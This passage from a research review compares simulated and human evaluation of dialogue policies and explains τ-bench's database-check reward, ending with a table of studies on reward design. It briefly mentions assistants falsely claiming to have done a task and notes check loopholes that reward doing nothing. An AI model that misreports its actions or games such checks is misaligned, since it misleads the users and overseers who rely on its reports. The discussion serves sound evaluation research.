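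Takanobu and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate and conclude that simulation is a valid alternative to costly human tests, especially early in development, though they say it greatly overestimates how well systems do with people. They give a separate correlation for each system, so the figures presumably measure how well the two kinds of test agree on individual dialogues or goals. The figures don't show whether simulation ranks systems correctly, as it must for a comparison of rewards.

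Simulation correctly identified the best system by a wide margin, but it did not predict the order of the other four. The system that ranked last in simulation ranked second with people, though it led the next two by only 4 percentage points.

The second and fourth systems in the table share a tracker. In simulation, the learned policy beat the hand-written one by 40.4 to 27.8 per cent. With people, it scored 14 per cent to the hand-written policy's 27, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. The two systems also generate their sentences differently, so the policy may not be the only cause. Even so, a 12.6-point lead in simulation was reversed with people, and many of the differences between rewards are smaller than that.

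The two columns also use different measures, objective success for the simulated figures and subjective success for the human ones. The drop is more worrying because callers in earlier trials often reported success for incomplete tasks.

GDPL wasn't among the five systems that people tried. In simulation, the best system succeeded 80.9 per cent of the time with its hand-written policy and 54.1 per cent with GDPL in its place. The gap widened as goals covered more domains. On goals with one domain, the hand-written policy succeeded 87 per cent of the time and GDPL 60, compared with 69 and 21 on goals with three. In ConvLab-2, the hand-written policy also beats PPO, by 81.3 to 71.7 per cent. These results support Paek's suspicion that many developers would do better to write rules, at least for tasks that rules can cover. But the simulated user also follows hand-written rules, which probably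 makes it unusually easy for a hand-written policy to handle.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish direct human evaluation, in which people talk to the system, from indirect evaluation, in which they read its dialogues with a simulator. Both the original human evaluation of GDPL and the one by Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke were indirect.

### Programmatic rewards for tool-using assistants

Language-model assistants that can use tools, such as a function for changing an order, have brought back a form of hand-designed reward. A program checks what the assistant has done instead of asking anyone to rate the conversation. The check in τ-bench, which developers can also use as a training reward, works roughly like this for a customer who wants to cancel one of two orders and know how much money will come back:

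1. The author of the task writes instructions for the simulated customer and lists the changes that a correct assistant would make to the shop's database.
2. The program makes those changes to a copy of the database and keeps the result as the expected final state.
3. The assistant talks to the customer and uses its tools on another copy of the database.
4. When the conversation ends, the program compares the two databases. D is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
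5. It also looks for required information in the assistant's messages, such as the amount of the refund. O is 1 if everything is there and 0 if anything is missing.

The reward is the product of the two results:

R = D · O

An assistant that claims to have cancelled the order without doing so gets 0 because the database is unchanged. An assistant that cancels both orders also gets 0. The check catches false claims like the one in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' booking experiment, which a language-model judge could miss if given only the conversation.

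The database check also misses some failures. If the customer asks for something the shop's rules forbid, the database should end up unchanged, so an assistant that does nothing gets full marks unless the check also requires it to say something specific. Rudeness and needless questions don't affect the reward as long as the simulated customer stays to the end.

The reward is also sparse. Many current methods train a model by comparing several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from those attempts if they all get the same reward. If the assistant succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the probability that eight attempts all fail is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. A judge that gives scores from 0 to 10 would distinguish between failures more often, though not necessarily correctly.

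The most direct evidence on combining a check with a learned reward comes from the older, smaller systems. Li, Lee and colleagues also used a programmatic check as their hand-designed reward, and DQN succeeded more often when they added a reward learned from human dialogues. This was despite measuring success with the same check, which favoured the policy trained on the check alone. The users were simulated and exchanged dialogue acts instead of sentences, so the result may not carry over to language models.

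Combining the two can also go wrong, as it did at ByteDance when Li, Xiang and colleagues summed rewards for accuracy and reply quality. Neither they nor Suh, Raj and colleagues compared a model trained only on a check with an otherwise identical one trained only on a judge's scores. In a suitable test, researchers would train three copies of an assistant, one on the check, one on the judge and one on both. People with real requests would then use all three, and the researchers would record what happened in the database and what the users thought.

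### The comparisons side by side

People talked to policies trained on different rewards in only a few of the experiments in the table: the trials with paid callers by Su and colleagues and by Ultes and colleagues, and the live test by Han and colleagues. Several others scored the policies on a measure close to what one of them had been trained on. In the last column, the figure for the learned reward comes first unless otherwise noted.

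| Study | Data for the reward | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (2000) | 219 rated calls | Callers' satisfaction | 31.7 v 27.5 for random strategies |
| Rieser and Lemon (2008) | Questionnaires from 21 drivers | Users' ratings | 10% higher than imitating operators |
| El Asri and colleagues (2013) | 600 scored simulated dialogues | The same scoring formula | 0.13 v 0.01 for the exact final score; intervals overlap |
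| Su and colleagues (2015), shaping | Simulated dialogues with known returns | Learning speed | Faster than the standard reward early on |
| Su and colleagues (2015), success model | Simulated calls labelled for success | Callers' reports | 89.5% v 84.9% for the agreement filter; may be chance |
| El Asri and colleagues (2016) | 1,734 dialogues with ratings | Predicted rating | 8.45 v 8.27 for a hand-written policy |
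| Su and colleagues (2016) | About 150 ratings per policy, 8,565 unrated calls | Callers' reports | 90.9% v 87.1% for asking everyone |
| Ultes and colleagues (2017), IQ | 200 annotated calls | Simulated success; callers' satisfaction | Success usually similar, sometimes lower; satisfaction slightly higher |
| Ultes and colleagues (2017), balancing | No ratings; 3,000 simulated dialogues per domain | Simulated success | Tuned v standard hand-designed reward: better in five of six domains |
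| Ultes, Miehle and Minker | Annotated bus calls | Simulated success | 56.3% v 45.4%; not significant |
| Liu and Lane (2018) | Recorded dialogues and examples of success | Simulated success | Gain of 7.4% v 4.2% for an unusual designed reward |
| Takanobu and colleagues (2019) | MultiWOZ human dialogues | Simulated success; readers' preference | 86.5% v 59.1%; readers agreed |
| Ultes (2020) | Annotated bus calls | Simulated success, 30% errors | 82% v 83% |
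| Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) | MultiWOZ human dialogues, plus users' goals | Simulated success | 98.5% v 87.0% with DQN |
| Hou and colleagues (2021), slot reward | MultiWOZ human dialogues, plus users' goals | Simulated success | 99.0% v 84.3% with DQN; 80.6% v 86.1% with PPO |
| Rojas-Barahona (2021) | 400 annotated bus calls | Simulated success | 97% v 81% on harder bus tasks; 44% v 99% on restaurants |
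| Ultes and Maier (2021) | Annotated bus calls, plus users' goals | Simulated success; estimated IQ | 88% v 90%; 2.34 v 1.96 |
| Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) | MultiWOZ dialogues ranked by a metric | The same metric | 106.8 v 97.8 without a learned reward |
| Shimoyama and colleagues (2023) | MultiWOZ human dialogues | Simulated success | Fixed learned reward with a repetition penalty beat GDPL |
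| Han and colleagues (2025) | A million replies, with and without hearts | Live hearts; helpfulness score | Hearts up 28%; helpfulness 1.28 v 1.53 without the hearts reward |
| Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) | Scores from a language-model judge, plus checked answers | Live sales | 16.5% more same-day transactions than a scripted system |
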